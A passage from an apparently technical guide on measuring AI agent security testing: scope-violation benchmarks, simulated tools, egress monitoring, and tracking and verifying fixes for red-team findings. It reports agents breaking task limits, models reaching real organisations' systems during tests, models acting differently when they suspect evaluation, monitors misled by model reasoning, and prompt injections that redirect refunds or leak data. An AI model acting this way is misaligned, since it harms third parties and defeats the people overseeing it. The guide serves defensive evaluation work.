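Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) combined a mechanical check with a judge on a larger scale in *ScopeBench* (unrelated to the cultural-norms test of the same name). They gave agents 30 security-testing tasks with written limits on what they could touch. Each environment contained a secret code that an agent could obtain only by breaking those limits, so submitting the code proved a violation. When an agent didn't submit the code, a judge model searched the full record of its actions. To report a violation, the judge had to cite a specific call and the limit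 it broke.

The combined label for a run is

violation = M + (1 − M) × J

where M is 1 if the mechanical check found a violation and J is 1 if the judge did. The judge can add violations but cannot overrule the mechanical check.

In 1,440 runs of eight models, the mechanical check found 227 violations and the judge found another 331. In 46 of those, the code appeared in a tool's output but the agent never submitted it, so searching the whole record for the code would have caught them without a judge. In the other 285, the agent crossed a limit without obtaining the code.

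An expert then labelled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, without seeing its verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flagged runs (72%) and found no violations among the cleared ones. At that precision, about 238 of the judge's 331 violations are real. Adding those from the mechanical check brings the total to about 465 violations, or 32% of runs. The mechanical check alone gave 16%, and the total before the correction was 39%.

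The judge's apparently perfect sensitivity is less certain. Finding no violations in a sample of 50 cleared runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, or about 50 missed violations among all 882 cleared runs.

The tasks involved no attacker, and the agents had no permitted way to finish them, so Caldwell and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for work that an agent can complete within the limits. The method still suits the retailer, which can count every forbidden ledger line as a violation and send the remaining attempts to a judge that is given the tool calls. The *ScopeBench* judge cost an average of $0.23 per attempt in its calibration test. At that price, 2,000 attempts a night would cost about $460, although the retailer's conversations are probably shorter.

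### How simulated tools distort the rate

*SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents with simulated results, warns that its attack success rate measures susceptibility in a controlled simulation and does not estimate how often deployed agents fail. The difference between the simulated and deployed failure rates depends partly on how the simulated tools behave.

A mock that accepts every request overstates the damage. Suppose 15 of the retailer's 23 ledger violations were refunds, and the real tool would have rejected 12 of them because the account didn't match the order. Only 11 attempts would then have caused harm.

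The same mock can also hide violations. If it never rejects anything, the team can't observe what the assistant does after a rejection, when it might try again or email a colleague to ask for a manual refund.

Mocks that return implausible errors cause different problems. If the refund tool reports that a valid order doesn't exist, the assistant may give up, which lowers the success rate for a reason unrelated to security, or it may look for another route. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it and become more likely to exceed its limits. A broken mock can therefore reduce the violation the team planned to measure and cause others it didn't expect.

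Some teams use a language model to simulate the tools' replies. This is quick to set up, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 31.2% from a 2024 study of this approach. The paper also finds that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks may differ in other ways, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

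*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulating model itself. In each of its 400 samples, drawn from 167 environments, the model must predict a tool's reply and the resulting state after a given action. The retailer could build a similar test from calls to its real refund software.

*AgentCanary* (2026) avoids scripted replies by building working copies of external tools, with the same interfaces, data formats and basic behaviour. These copies can reveal failures that depend on earlier actions or on how an agent recovers from an error. For the retailer, the copy needs the real tool's validation rules. It also needs a record of each order, so that an order the assistant has refunded still appears as refunded when the assistant next checks it.

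### When the target recognises the test

A model may work out that its tools are fake, or that somebody is testing its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) calls these simulation awareness and evaluation awareness, and says they can distort results in opposite directions. A model that thinks nothing is real may take harmful actions it would otherwise avoid, and one that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual. Most of the models in that investigation considered, in more than half of their samples, whether internet services were simulated.

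*SayDo* (2026), which tests models in conversation and as robot controllers, found that models acted unsafely less often when they suspected they were being tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed this suspicion and 39% of the others. Two other open models showed the same pattern. This is only a correlation. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a test but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

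A September assessment by Anthropic found evidence of the opposite effect. It used a simulated internet to recreate a security exercise in which Claude models had reached real systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. Whenever Opus 5 took such an action, it had said it believed the environment was simulated. That belief was correct, so the test can't show what Opus 5 would have done on real systems.

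Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test can give the wrong trend. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute (AISI) results for two successive Claude models. When AISI asked the models afterwards, the share of tests they recognised rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. However, asking afterwards may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

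A model's stated belief may also be unreliable. During the original exercise, Mythos 5 identified signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool outputs one at a time, they labelled 79% of the outputs as probably real. Anthropic had accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation, and later wrote that it should have been more cautious. A judge should therefore never excuse a forbidden action because the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was fake.

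Suppose the retailer's assistant mentions that it may be in a test in 60 of its 400 attempts. Two of those 60 attempts contain violations (3.3%), compared with 31 of the other 340 (9.1%). Awareness of the test may be lowering the violation rate, but goals that look artificial may also be harder to achieve. To separate these explanations, the team can randomly choose half the attempts for each goal, give them more realistic customer histories and documents, and compare the results with the other half.

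Realistic tests can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments of GPT-5.2 with traditional handwritten tests on three measures of evaluation awareness. All three rates in the simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those in production, and were generally much closer to production than the rates in traditional tests.

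### Checking the mocks against real tools

The retailer can measure how accurate its mocks are by repeating some tests in staging, a private copy of the product used for trials before release. Staging runs the real refund software on test accounts that hold no money, and it uses a real email server that delivers only to the team's mailboxes.

The easier check replays stored tool calls. The team takes 200 calls from the ledger, including all the forbidden ones, and sends each to the staging tool from the same starting state. It then compares the mock with the staging tool on whether each accepted the call, what it returned and what changed. Suppose 14 calls get a different result, and 12 of these are the refunds that the mock accepted but the real software rejects. An engineer can then add the missing account check to the mock.

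Replaying single calls doesn't show what the assistant would have done after a different reply. To find that out, the team must rerun whole attempts. It could make five attempts at each of the 40 goals with the mocks and five in staging, using the same build and judge. If results vary within each goal as much as they did earlier, the margin of error for the difference between the two success rates would be about ±5 percentage points. A fall from 12% with mocks to 3% in staging would be clear, but a fall to 9% could be due to chance.

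If the rates differ, the team should repair the mock and rerun the slice. Multiplying later results by the ratio of the two rates would be unreliable, because the ratio depends on the mix of goals. The check is worth repeating every month and whenever a real tool changes.

The team can also check whether the tests look realistic. Anthropic's "realism win rate" measures how distinguishable its audit transcripts are from real deployments. In a simple version, reviewers would see pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use with personal details removed, and pick which is the test. If they are right about half the time, they can't tell the difference.

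### Egress metrics

The ledger records only what happens on simulated tools. An agent that can run code or open web pages may also connect to real systems, so the harness needs a separate record of outbound traffic. Anthropic's August guidance is to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own API, and verify this before every evaluation.

Five metrics show whether containment is working. A run here means one attempt.

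| Metric | How to calculate it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected connections that succeeded | Count connections to destinations that the test plan doesn't allow | Stop all testing after a single one |
| Blocked attempts per 1,000 runs | Blocked connections ÷ runs × 1,000 | Investigate a rise or a new destination |
| Share of runs with complete logs | Runs with network records from start to end ÷ all runs started | Treat runs with missing logs as unknown |
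| Daily test connection | Try a harmless connection that the environment should block | Stop testing if it succeeds or leaves no record |
| Time to detection | Time from the event until an alert or a person identifies it | Report the median and the longest |

If the retailer's nightly run of 2,000 attempts produces 14 blocked connections, the rate is 7 per 1,000 attempts. Twelve of the 14 may come from a single attempt in which the agent kept retrying, so the report should also give the number of attempts that had a blocked connection. Some blocked connections will be harmless, such as a software package checking for updates.

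Suppose the logs show no successful unexpected connections, but only 1,960 of the 2,000 attempts (98%) have complete logs. The result applies only to those 1,960 attempts. The denominator must come from the harness's list of started attempts, because a count of log files would omit any attempt whose log is missing.

The daily test connection should go to a server that the team owns. The test passes if the connection is blocked, appears in the log and triggers the alert. This also checks that the logging works, so the team doesn't mistake a broken log for a quiet night. The team should repeat the test from every machine the agent can reach, because their network settings may differ from those of the machine where the agent starts.

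Measured time to detection is always somewhat too short because it leaves out events nobody has found yet. A late discovery can considerably increase the longest recorded time, as happened in 2026.

### Test incidents in 2026

Several organisations disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had acted on real systems during security tests.

| Disclosure | What it counted | When it happened | When staff noticed |
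|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 3 incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs | April onwards | 23–24 July |
| Anthropic, September | 4 incidents in 7 runs | January onwards | Fourth incident found in August |
| AISI, August | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | 25–28 July | 28 July |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the activity.

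A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the fact that the April incident went undetected for roughly three months. An earlier incident, from January, went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts that included it, and staff found them only in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

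A daily test connection from the affected machines could have revealed the open route before any model used it. Reviewing a few transcripts would probably not have revealed it. In its August post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs (1 − 0.99^7), and a 10% sample would have had a 52% chance. An automatic rule can check the network log of every run.

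Network logs also don't depend on the model's account of what it is doing. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which led it to classify the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% without the reasoning. In another incident, the monitor detected the harm only with the reasoning, so it is safer to run such a monitor both ways.

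Counting unexpected destinations would have been less useful at AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents took harmful actions aimed at real people and organisations. General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. A team that allows internet access needs similar controls, with a list of permitted actions as well as destinations.

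A report should give both the number of actions and the number of runs in which they occurred, because one run can include several actions. In AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 21% of its runs, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. The interval is probably too narrow because the runs weren't independent, as one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

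The 8% of runs affected at AISI and the roughly 4 in 100,000 in Anthropic's July count measure different things. AISI ran one difficult challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a much larger collection of evaluations for unauthorised access to real systems.

Meta also reported an incident in which a model had unintended internet access. Its statement, quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Irregular also ran the environment in Anthropic's incidents, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) links Irregular to an incident with an OpenAI model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the public disclosures as being about the same underlying issue, so counting each company's announcement separately would overstate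 the number of independent failures.

Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. A short trial before the main evaluation would therefore probably miss them. Irregular also found that existing monitors flag most of the hostile actions that a security exercise is meant to contain, which makes the few dangerous ones hard to find. The retailer has an easier task because its tests should produce almost no outside traffic.

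In one scenario, a fictional company's name matched a real domain that Irregular's initial check had missed. Irregular now recommends rechecking names before every run because people constantly register new domains. The retailer can avoid this problem by using only domain names reserved for testing, which nobody can register.

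## Tracking how long findings stay open

Human reviewers checked the retailer's 400 attempts and confirmed 33 violations. They have to turn these violations into findings before anyone can track the repairs.

### Turning violations into findings

To confirm a finding, a person checks the violation against the policy and repeats the attack from the stored record. The attack doesn't have to work every time. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which invites outsiders to report problems, accepts an agent hijacking only if it works at least 50% of the time. That threshold filters out lucky results, but it is too strict for the retailer. By the judge's count, attacks reached only four of the 40 goals in at least half the attempts. An attack that works one time in ten will still succeed about 40 times if 400 customer questions bring up a planted document.

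An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten repeats in a row (0.9^10). The stored output proves that the violation happened, so failed repeats lower the estimated success rate but don't invalidate the finding.

The next step is grouping. A practical rule is that two violations belong to the same finding if one repair would stop both. Under this rule, the 33 violations become six findings:

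| Finding | Violations | Repair | Severity | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund sent to an account named in a document | 12 | Take the account from the order | Medium | Payments |
| Refund for goods nobody returned | 3 | Require a return record | High | Payments |
| Order details emailed to an outside address | 5 | Restrict recipients | High | Email |
| Planted link emailed to a customer | 3 | Allow only approved links | Medium | Email |
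| Another customer's address shown in the chat | 6 | Limit the records the assistant can read | High | Customer data |
| Promise of a forbidden refund | 4 | Check replies against the refund rules | Low | Chat |

Using a different rule would change every later count. Suppose the 33 violations came from 11 attack goals, four of them involving email. A month later, the team has fixed everything except the two email findings.

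| Grouping rule | Findings | Still open | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per violation | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| One per attack goal | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| One per repair | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| One per underlying weakness | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If the team recorded one finding per violation, doubling the attempts would roughly double the number of findings. All 33 violations happened because the assistant obeys instructions in documents, so the team could record a single finding for that weakness, but it might never close. Recording one finding per repair gives each engineer something to finish. Reviewers have to guess the repair, though, so the owner should confirm the grouping. The team can link all six findings to a parent record for the shared weakness.

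Some chat attacks need to be recorded by technique. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* looks for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as general techniques that reliably produce forbidden responses whatever the request. For these attacks, the finding is the technique itself, and the goals it reached are evidence of how widely it works.

Engineers merge and split findings as they learn more. A merged finding should keep the earliest date of the findings it combines, and each part of a split finding should keep the original date. Otherwise, anyone could make an old finding look new by merging or splitting it.

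### Rating severity

Microsoft (2023) extended its severity scale for software flaws to cover AI systems. As of November 2024, Microsoft rated a prompt injection Critical if it let an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user had to click at least once, the rating fell to Important. Microsoft treated an injection that only changed the model's output as a content issue and assessed it separately. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt was out of scope.

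On this scale, the finding about emailed order details would probably be Critical, because the customer whose question brings up the planted document has not approved anything. A strict reader could still call the question an interaction, so the team should settle that in its rules to keep reviewers from rating the same attack differently. The promise of a refund would be a content issue.

Google's rewards for reports about its AI products follow a similar order. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for the same attack in a standard product. Stealing sensitive data from a flagship product also earns up to $15,000. The rewards depend on the harm and on the importance of the product, as a severity rating should.

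The mock-effect ledger provides evidence for the rating. The refunds to outside accounts are rated only Medium because the real tool would reject them, and the rating must rise if anyone removes that check. A low success rate is a weaker reason to lower a rating. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), part of the US government's rules for the cloud services it uses, warns that providers who carelessly rate flaws as unlikely to be exploitable are more likely to be harmed by one.

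### Five dates for each finding

| Date | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | The earliest stored attempt that shows the weakness | 3 March |
| Confirmed | A person verifies the violation and opens the finding | 5 March |
| Assigned | An owner accepts it | 6 March |
| Mitigated | A temporary measure lowers the severity | 9 March |
| Verified fixed | The repair passes its retest | 17 March |

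This finding took 14, 12 or 11 days to fix, depending on whether the clock started when the weakness was first seen, confirmed or assigned. The service level, which is the time allowed for a repair, should run from confirmation to the verified fix. If it started at assignment, the time a finding spent waiting for an owner would not count. The first-seen date is unsuitable because it can move backwards. If a better judge rescores January's outputs and finds the same weakness, the first-seen date moves to January, and a finding that was on time could become two months late.

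Measuring how long a finding stays open from the date it is confirmed has a loophole too, because time lost to slow review isn't counted. The team can close the loophole by also reporting the median time from when a finding is first seen to when it is confirmed.

Government rules differ on when to start counting. The deadlines in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) run from when the provider evaluates the flaw. According to the software company Automox, deadlines for US federal agencies run from when the agency detects the flaw on one of its systems or when the government lists it as exploited, whichever comes first.

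Mitigation needs its own, shorter limit. The retailer might allow 3 days to mitigate a high-severity finding and 30 days to verify its fix. For a medium-severity finding, it might allow 14 days and 60 days. Low-severity findings could wait for the next major release.

### Pauses, accepted risks and reopened findings

Teams often stop counting days while they wait for information, a supplier or the end of a holiday freeze on releases. An attacker doesn't have to wait, so the main figure managers use to judge exposure should count every calendar day. A second figure, for judging the team, can count only the days the team had the finding. A finding that is 50 days old and spent 30 of them with a supplier has breached a 30-day limit, although the team has had it for only 20 days.

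A manager may accept a risk because the repair would cost too much or disable a useful feature. The weakness still exists, so the programme should keep tracking how long the finding has been open, in a separate row with the manager's name, the reason and an expiry date. When that date passes, the manager has to renew the decision or order a repair.

A reopened finding should keep its identifier and its original confirmation date. Suppose the team confirms a finding on day 0 and closes it on day 8, a retest fails on day 20, and a second repair passes on day 26. If the first repair never worked, the finding was open for all 26 days. If nightly tests passed from day 8 until a new release broke the repair on day 20, it was open for 14 days, 8 before the first repair and 6 after the release. Filing the failed retest as a new finding would hide the difference, because both cases would be recorded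 as one finding open for 8 days and another open for 6.

### Faults that only the supplier can repair

The retailer can't retrain its supplier's model to ignore instructions in documents, but it can restrict the email tool to addresses on the customer's account. The finding should therefore have two linked parts: a report to the supplier, with its own dates, and the retailer's mitigation, with the usual time limit. The retailer shouldn't delay the mitigation while it waits for the supplier.

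The supplier may not accept the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, 10 accepted reports about it, compared with only 3 of 11 for jailbreaks. Companies' reasons for excluding AI weaknesses included that the behaviour was expected, that nobody could reproduce it consistently, and, in OpenAI's words, that it "cannot be fixed directly".

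Reports may also need to go through a separate channel. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks and other model-safety issues out of its policy for assigning public identifiers to vulnerabilities and directs people elsewhere to report them. Anthropic excludes these issues from its main bug bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. The retailer should find the right channel before it has anything urgent to report.

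Of the policies that mention AI, 65% include a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. Some promise only to reply "as soon as possible", while OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of technical vulnerabilities within three business days. These commitments cover replies, which may come long before a fix. Few published figures show how long AI weaknesses take to fix, so the retailer has little to help it judge how long its own findings stay open.

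If the supplier doesn't answer, the retailer needs a deadline for escalating the report. When Anthropic finds a flaw in other people's software, it aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. It shortens its target for public disclosure to 7 days if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. The retailer could contact a senior person at the supplier after 15 days, and switch off the affected tool if attacks begin.

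### Why the average time to fix misleads

Suppose the retailer confirmed ten high-severity findings over the past quarter. It closed six of them, after 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12 days. The other four are still open after 20, 35, 50 and 70 days.

The usual dashboard figure is the mean time to fix, which averages only the closed findings:

(3 + 5 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12) ÷ 6 = 7.3 days

This mean leaves out the four hardest findings and gets worse when the team repairs them. Closing the 70-day finding today would raise it to 16.3 days, and closing all four would raise it to 21.9. The chart would therefore look worst on the day the team cleared its backlog. A team that wanted a low mean would repair the easy findings and leave the old ones open.

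Ordinary software security seems to have the same problem. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to full repair was 43 days. That median probably leaves out the vulnerabilities still open, because fewer than half were repaired at all.

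### Building a Kaplan–Meier curve

Medical researchers have a similar difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that these patients survived at least until the end, but not how long they will live. The Kaplan–Meier curve, published in 1958, uses this partial information. For findings, it estimates the share still open t days after confirmation:

S(t) = product, over every closing day up to t, of (1 − d/n)

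Here d is the number of findings closed at that age in days, and n is the number still open and under observation just before it. The curve starts at 100%, and at each age when findings closed, it is multiplied by the share of the n findings that stayed open.

| Day | Open just before (n) | Closed (d) | Multiply by | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
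| 6 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 40% |

The median is the first day on which the curve reaches 50% or less. Here that is day 10, only slightly longer than the mean of 7.3 days. The useful part of this curve is the flat stretch at 40% from day 12 to day 70, which shows that the team either repairs a high-severity finding within two weeks or doesn't repair it at all. The curve never falls to 25%, so the time by which three quarters of findings close is unknown, and the report should show it as "not reached".

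In this example, every open finding has been open longer than the slowest repair took, so simple counting would give the same percentages. The method matters more when some findings are new. If the team also had an eleventh finding, confirmed 7 days ago and still open, it would count in n on days 3, 5 and 6, then drop out because its later outcome is unknown. The curve would become 91%, 82%, 73%, 62%, 52% and 42%, and the median would move to 12 days. Ignoring the new finding, or treating it as closed on day 7, would leave the median at 10 days.

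Ten findings give only a rough estimate of the share still open. If 4 of 10 are open, the 95% Wilson interval is 17% to 69%, so a quarterly curve, which covers more findings, is more useful than a weekly one. Each severity level needs a separate curve, because quick repairs of minor findings could hide slow repairs of serious ones.

The method assumes that findings that leave observation early would have closed at the same rate as the rest. That is reasonable for a new finding, but not for one that a manager removes because it is hard to repair. Suppose somebody had marked the four open findings as accepted risks on day 2 and the software had stopped tracking them. The curve would then depend only on the six easy findings, reaching zero on day 12 with a median of 6 days. Accepted risks should therefore stay in the curve as open findings.

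### Counting breaches of the service level

With a 30-day limit, none of the six closed findings was late, so a report based only on closed findings would show a breach rate of 0%. Three open findings are already past 30 days, so they count as breaches even though nobody has fixed them. The 20-day finding could still meet the limit, so it doesn't count yet. The breach rate is therefore 3 of the 9 findings whose outcome is known, or 33%.

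The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still open at day 30 is 40%, because it includes the 20-day-old finding and no finding older than 12 days has closed. The actual share for these ten findings will be 30% if the team repairs that finding by day 30 and 40% if it doesn't.

The simple breach rate can be too low when many findings are recent, because an on-time repair counts immediately but a breach can't count until day 30. If the team confirms ten more findings this week and quickly closes four, the rate falls from 3 in 9 to 3 in 13, or 23%, even though the other six may all turn out late. Counting only findings confirmed at least 30 days ago avoids this. The 3 in 9 above meets that condition if the team confirmed all six closed findings more than 30 days ago.

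The report should give breaches for each severity, next to the ages of the open findings:

| Severity | Limit | Fixed in time | Breached | Not yet due | Breach share | Median open age | Oldest open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 days | 6 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 42.5 days | 70 days |
| Medium | 60 days | 9 | 1 | 5 | 10% | 18 days | 66 days |

"Breached" includes findings that the team fixed late and those still open past the limit. Pooling the two rows would give 4 breaches in 19 findings, or 21%, which would understate the breach rate for high-severity findings.

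The median open age is easy to understand, but it can fall even when nothing has been repaired. If tonight's run produces six new high-severity findings, the median drops from 42.5 days to zero. The oldest open finding would still be 70 days old, so the team should report both figures. Once about 20 findings are open, the team can add the 90th percentile, which shows whether the oldest finding is an exception or one of many old findings.

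### Deadlines in ordinary security

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed its deadlines for federal agencies in June 2026. Its previous directive gave agencies two weeks to repair most recent vulnerabilities on its list of those known to be exploited, whatever the circumstances. Under the new one, BOD 26-04, CISA (2026) sets the deadline according to whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a security company, describes five levels:

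| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for an earlier break-in | Known exploitation and total control of the system |
| 3 days | Exposed system, automated attack and total control, but no known exploitation |
| 14 days | Most other flaws with known exploitation |
| 60 days | Internal system, automated attack and partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four conditions |

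Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's vulnerabilities, 1% fell into the three-day group and about 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, wrote on LinkedIn that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that companies will mistake them for a schedule for everyone.

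FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for government use, had planned to make its own new rules mandatory in June 2027. After CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. For Class C services, the second strictest of its four classes, the rules recommend these maximum times:

| Potential impact | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
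|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| 2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The FedRAMP deadlines in this table are similar to the retailer's 3-day limit for mitigation. A provider can meet them with a partial mitigation that lowers the impact rating, so they aren't comparable to the retailer's 30-day limit for a high-severity finding.

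### When there is no patch

CISA assumes in its directive that a patch usually exists, and Wiley Rein notes that the guidance does not address vulnerabilities without one. Many AI weaknesses have no patch. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security loophole, which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a useful feature. For an abuse risk, Google aims to limit exploitation at scale while keeping the feature. Google also warns, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible.

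FedRAMP's distinction between mitigation and remediation is the most useful part to borrow. Remediation removes a vulnerability, while mitigation only reduces its risk. Even full mitigation, which makes the risk negligible, leaves the vulnerability in place. If the retailer restricts its email tool to approved addresses, that mitigates the leak through email, but the assistant still follows instructions in planted documents. The finding can move to a lower severity with a longer time limit, but it should stay open because a new tool could make the same weakness dangerous again. FedRAMP makes an exception for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, which providers should remediate by CISA's dates even after full mitigation.

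CISA's four questions also work for an AI product, with some changes:

- Exposure depends on who can put text in front of the assistant. A guide that only five employees can edit is less exposed than a page of customer reviews.
- No public list will show whether attackers have used a weakness in the retailer's own assistant, so the team has to search its production logs.
- The harness has already automated most of the attack. Planting the document may still require access that a real attacker would struggle to get.
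- Control depends on the tools. A weakness that reaches the refund tool matters more than one that affects only the wording of a reply.

The deadline should change when the answers change. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that under CISA's directive an agency can gain time by taking a system off the internet. The retailer could gain time by removing outside documents from the search index, and would lose time by giving the assistant a new payment tool. Minor faults in the model itself can wait for the supplier's next major release, a natural equivalent of CISA's "next major upgrade", as long as the team retests them when the release arrives.

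CISA's check for an earlier break-in applies directly to the retailer. Once it confirms that planted documents can redirect refunds, someone should search for past refunds sent to accounts that didn't match the order, because a repair stops future losses but doesn't show whether an attacker found the weakness before the red team did.

FedRAMP also requires providers to treat failures of their detection and response process as vulnerabilities. In the retailer's earlier report, all 200 direct requests in Spanish timed out, so that slice went untested. That failure should get its own finding, with an owner and a deadline, because any weakness in the slice won't appear in the age figures until the tests run.

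## Proving that fixes work and keep working

A finding closes when its repair passes a retest. If the retest is too weak, the team will close findings that attackers can still use, and every figure on the age of findings will look better than it should. Three rates help to check whether the retest is strong enough.

| Rate | Count | Divide by | Retailer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remediation rate | Findings due that have a verified fix | Findings past their time limit, including accepted risks | 6 of 9 (67%) |
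| Reopen rate | Findings that came back within 90 days of their fix | Findings with a fix verified at least 90 days ago | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Regression pass rate | Regression cases that met their pass rule | All cases scheduled for the run | 190 of 200 (95%) |

The remediation rate here covers high-severity findings, both open and closed. Dividing by closed findings alone would always give 100%. A late repair counts towards the remediation rate but not towards the share of findings that met the service level. If the team fixes its 70-day-old finding tomorrow, the remediation rate rises to 7 of 9, but the breach rate stays at 3 of 9.

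A fix counts towards the remediation rate only once it has been verified. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test in which GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, targeted a vending machine run by an AI agent. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a $100 item for the same amount and cancelled another customer's order. New safeguards were still being tested when the article was published, so the remediation rate for these three weaknesses would have been zero.

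With only 25 findings, the reopen rate has a 95% interval of 4% to 30%. The rate also depends on whether anyone retests the fixes. If only 10 of the 25 findings have a regression case, the other 15 will rarely be reopened, even if their fixes fail. The report should therefore include the number of findings that have a regression case.

A case that times out does not count as a pass in the regression pass rate. If 6 of 200 cases time out and the other 194 pass, the rate is 97%, not 100%.

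### How many clean retests are enough

An attack on a language model can fail by luck, so a few failed attacks don't prove that a repair works. If the attack still succeeds 5% of the time after the repair, the repair will pass ten independent retests about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Ruling out a 5% success rate at 95% confidence takes 59 independent retests with no successful attacks (0.95^59 < 0.05).

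| Success rate after the repair | Chance of passing ten retests | Clean runs needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests 20 to 50 runs for a regression test and 50 to 100 for an adversarial test. If the attack fails in every run, 20 runs rule out attack success rates above 14%, 50 rule out rates above 6%, and 100 rule out rates above 3%.

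The guide suggests a single run for testing one tool, because ordinary software gives the same answer every time. This is a good reason to prefer fixes in software. If the retailer's refund tool takes the account number from the order, the team can test it once by naming a different account and checking where the money goes. The team needs repeated runs only to find out whether the assistant still promises the customer a forbidden refund.

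The team should set the number of runs in advance. Suppose one of the 59 runs succeeds, and the team then extends the test to 93 runs and accepts the repair if no more succeed. A plan that allowed one success in 93 runs from the start would have excluded a 5% success rate. Adding runs only after a success gives a bad repair a second chance to pass, so a repair that leaves a 5% rate would pass 7.5% of the time. Allowing any successes makes sense only for minor findings, since a confirmed success shows that the weakness is still there.

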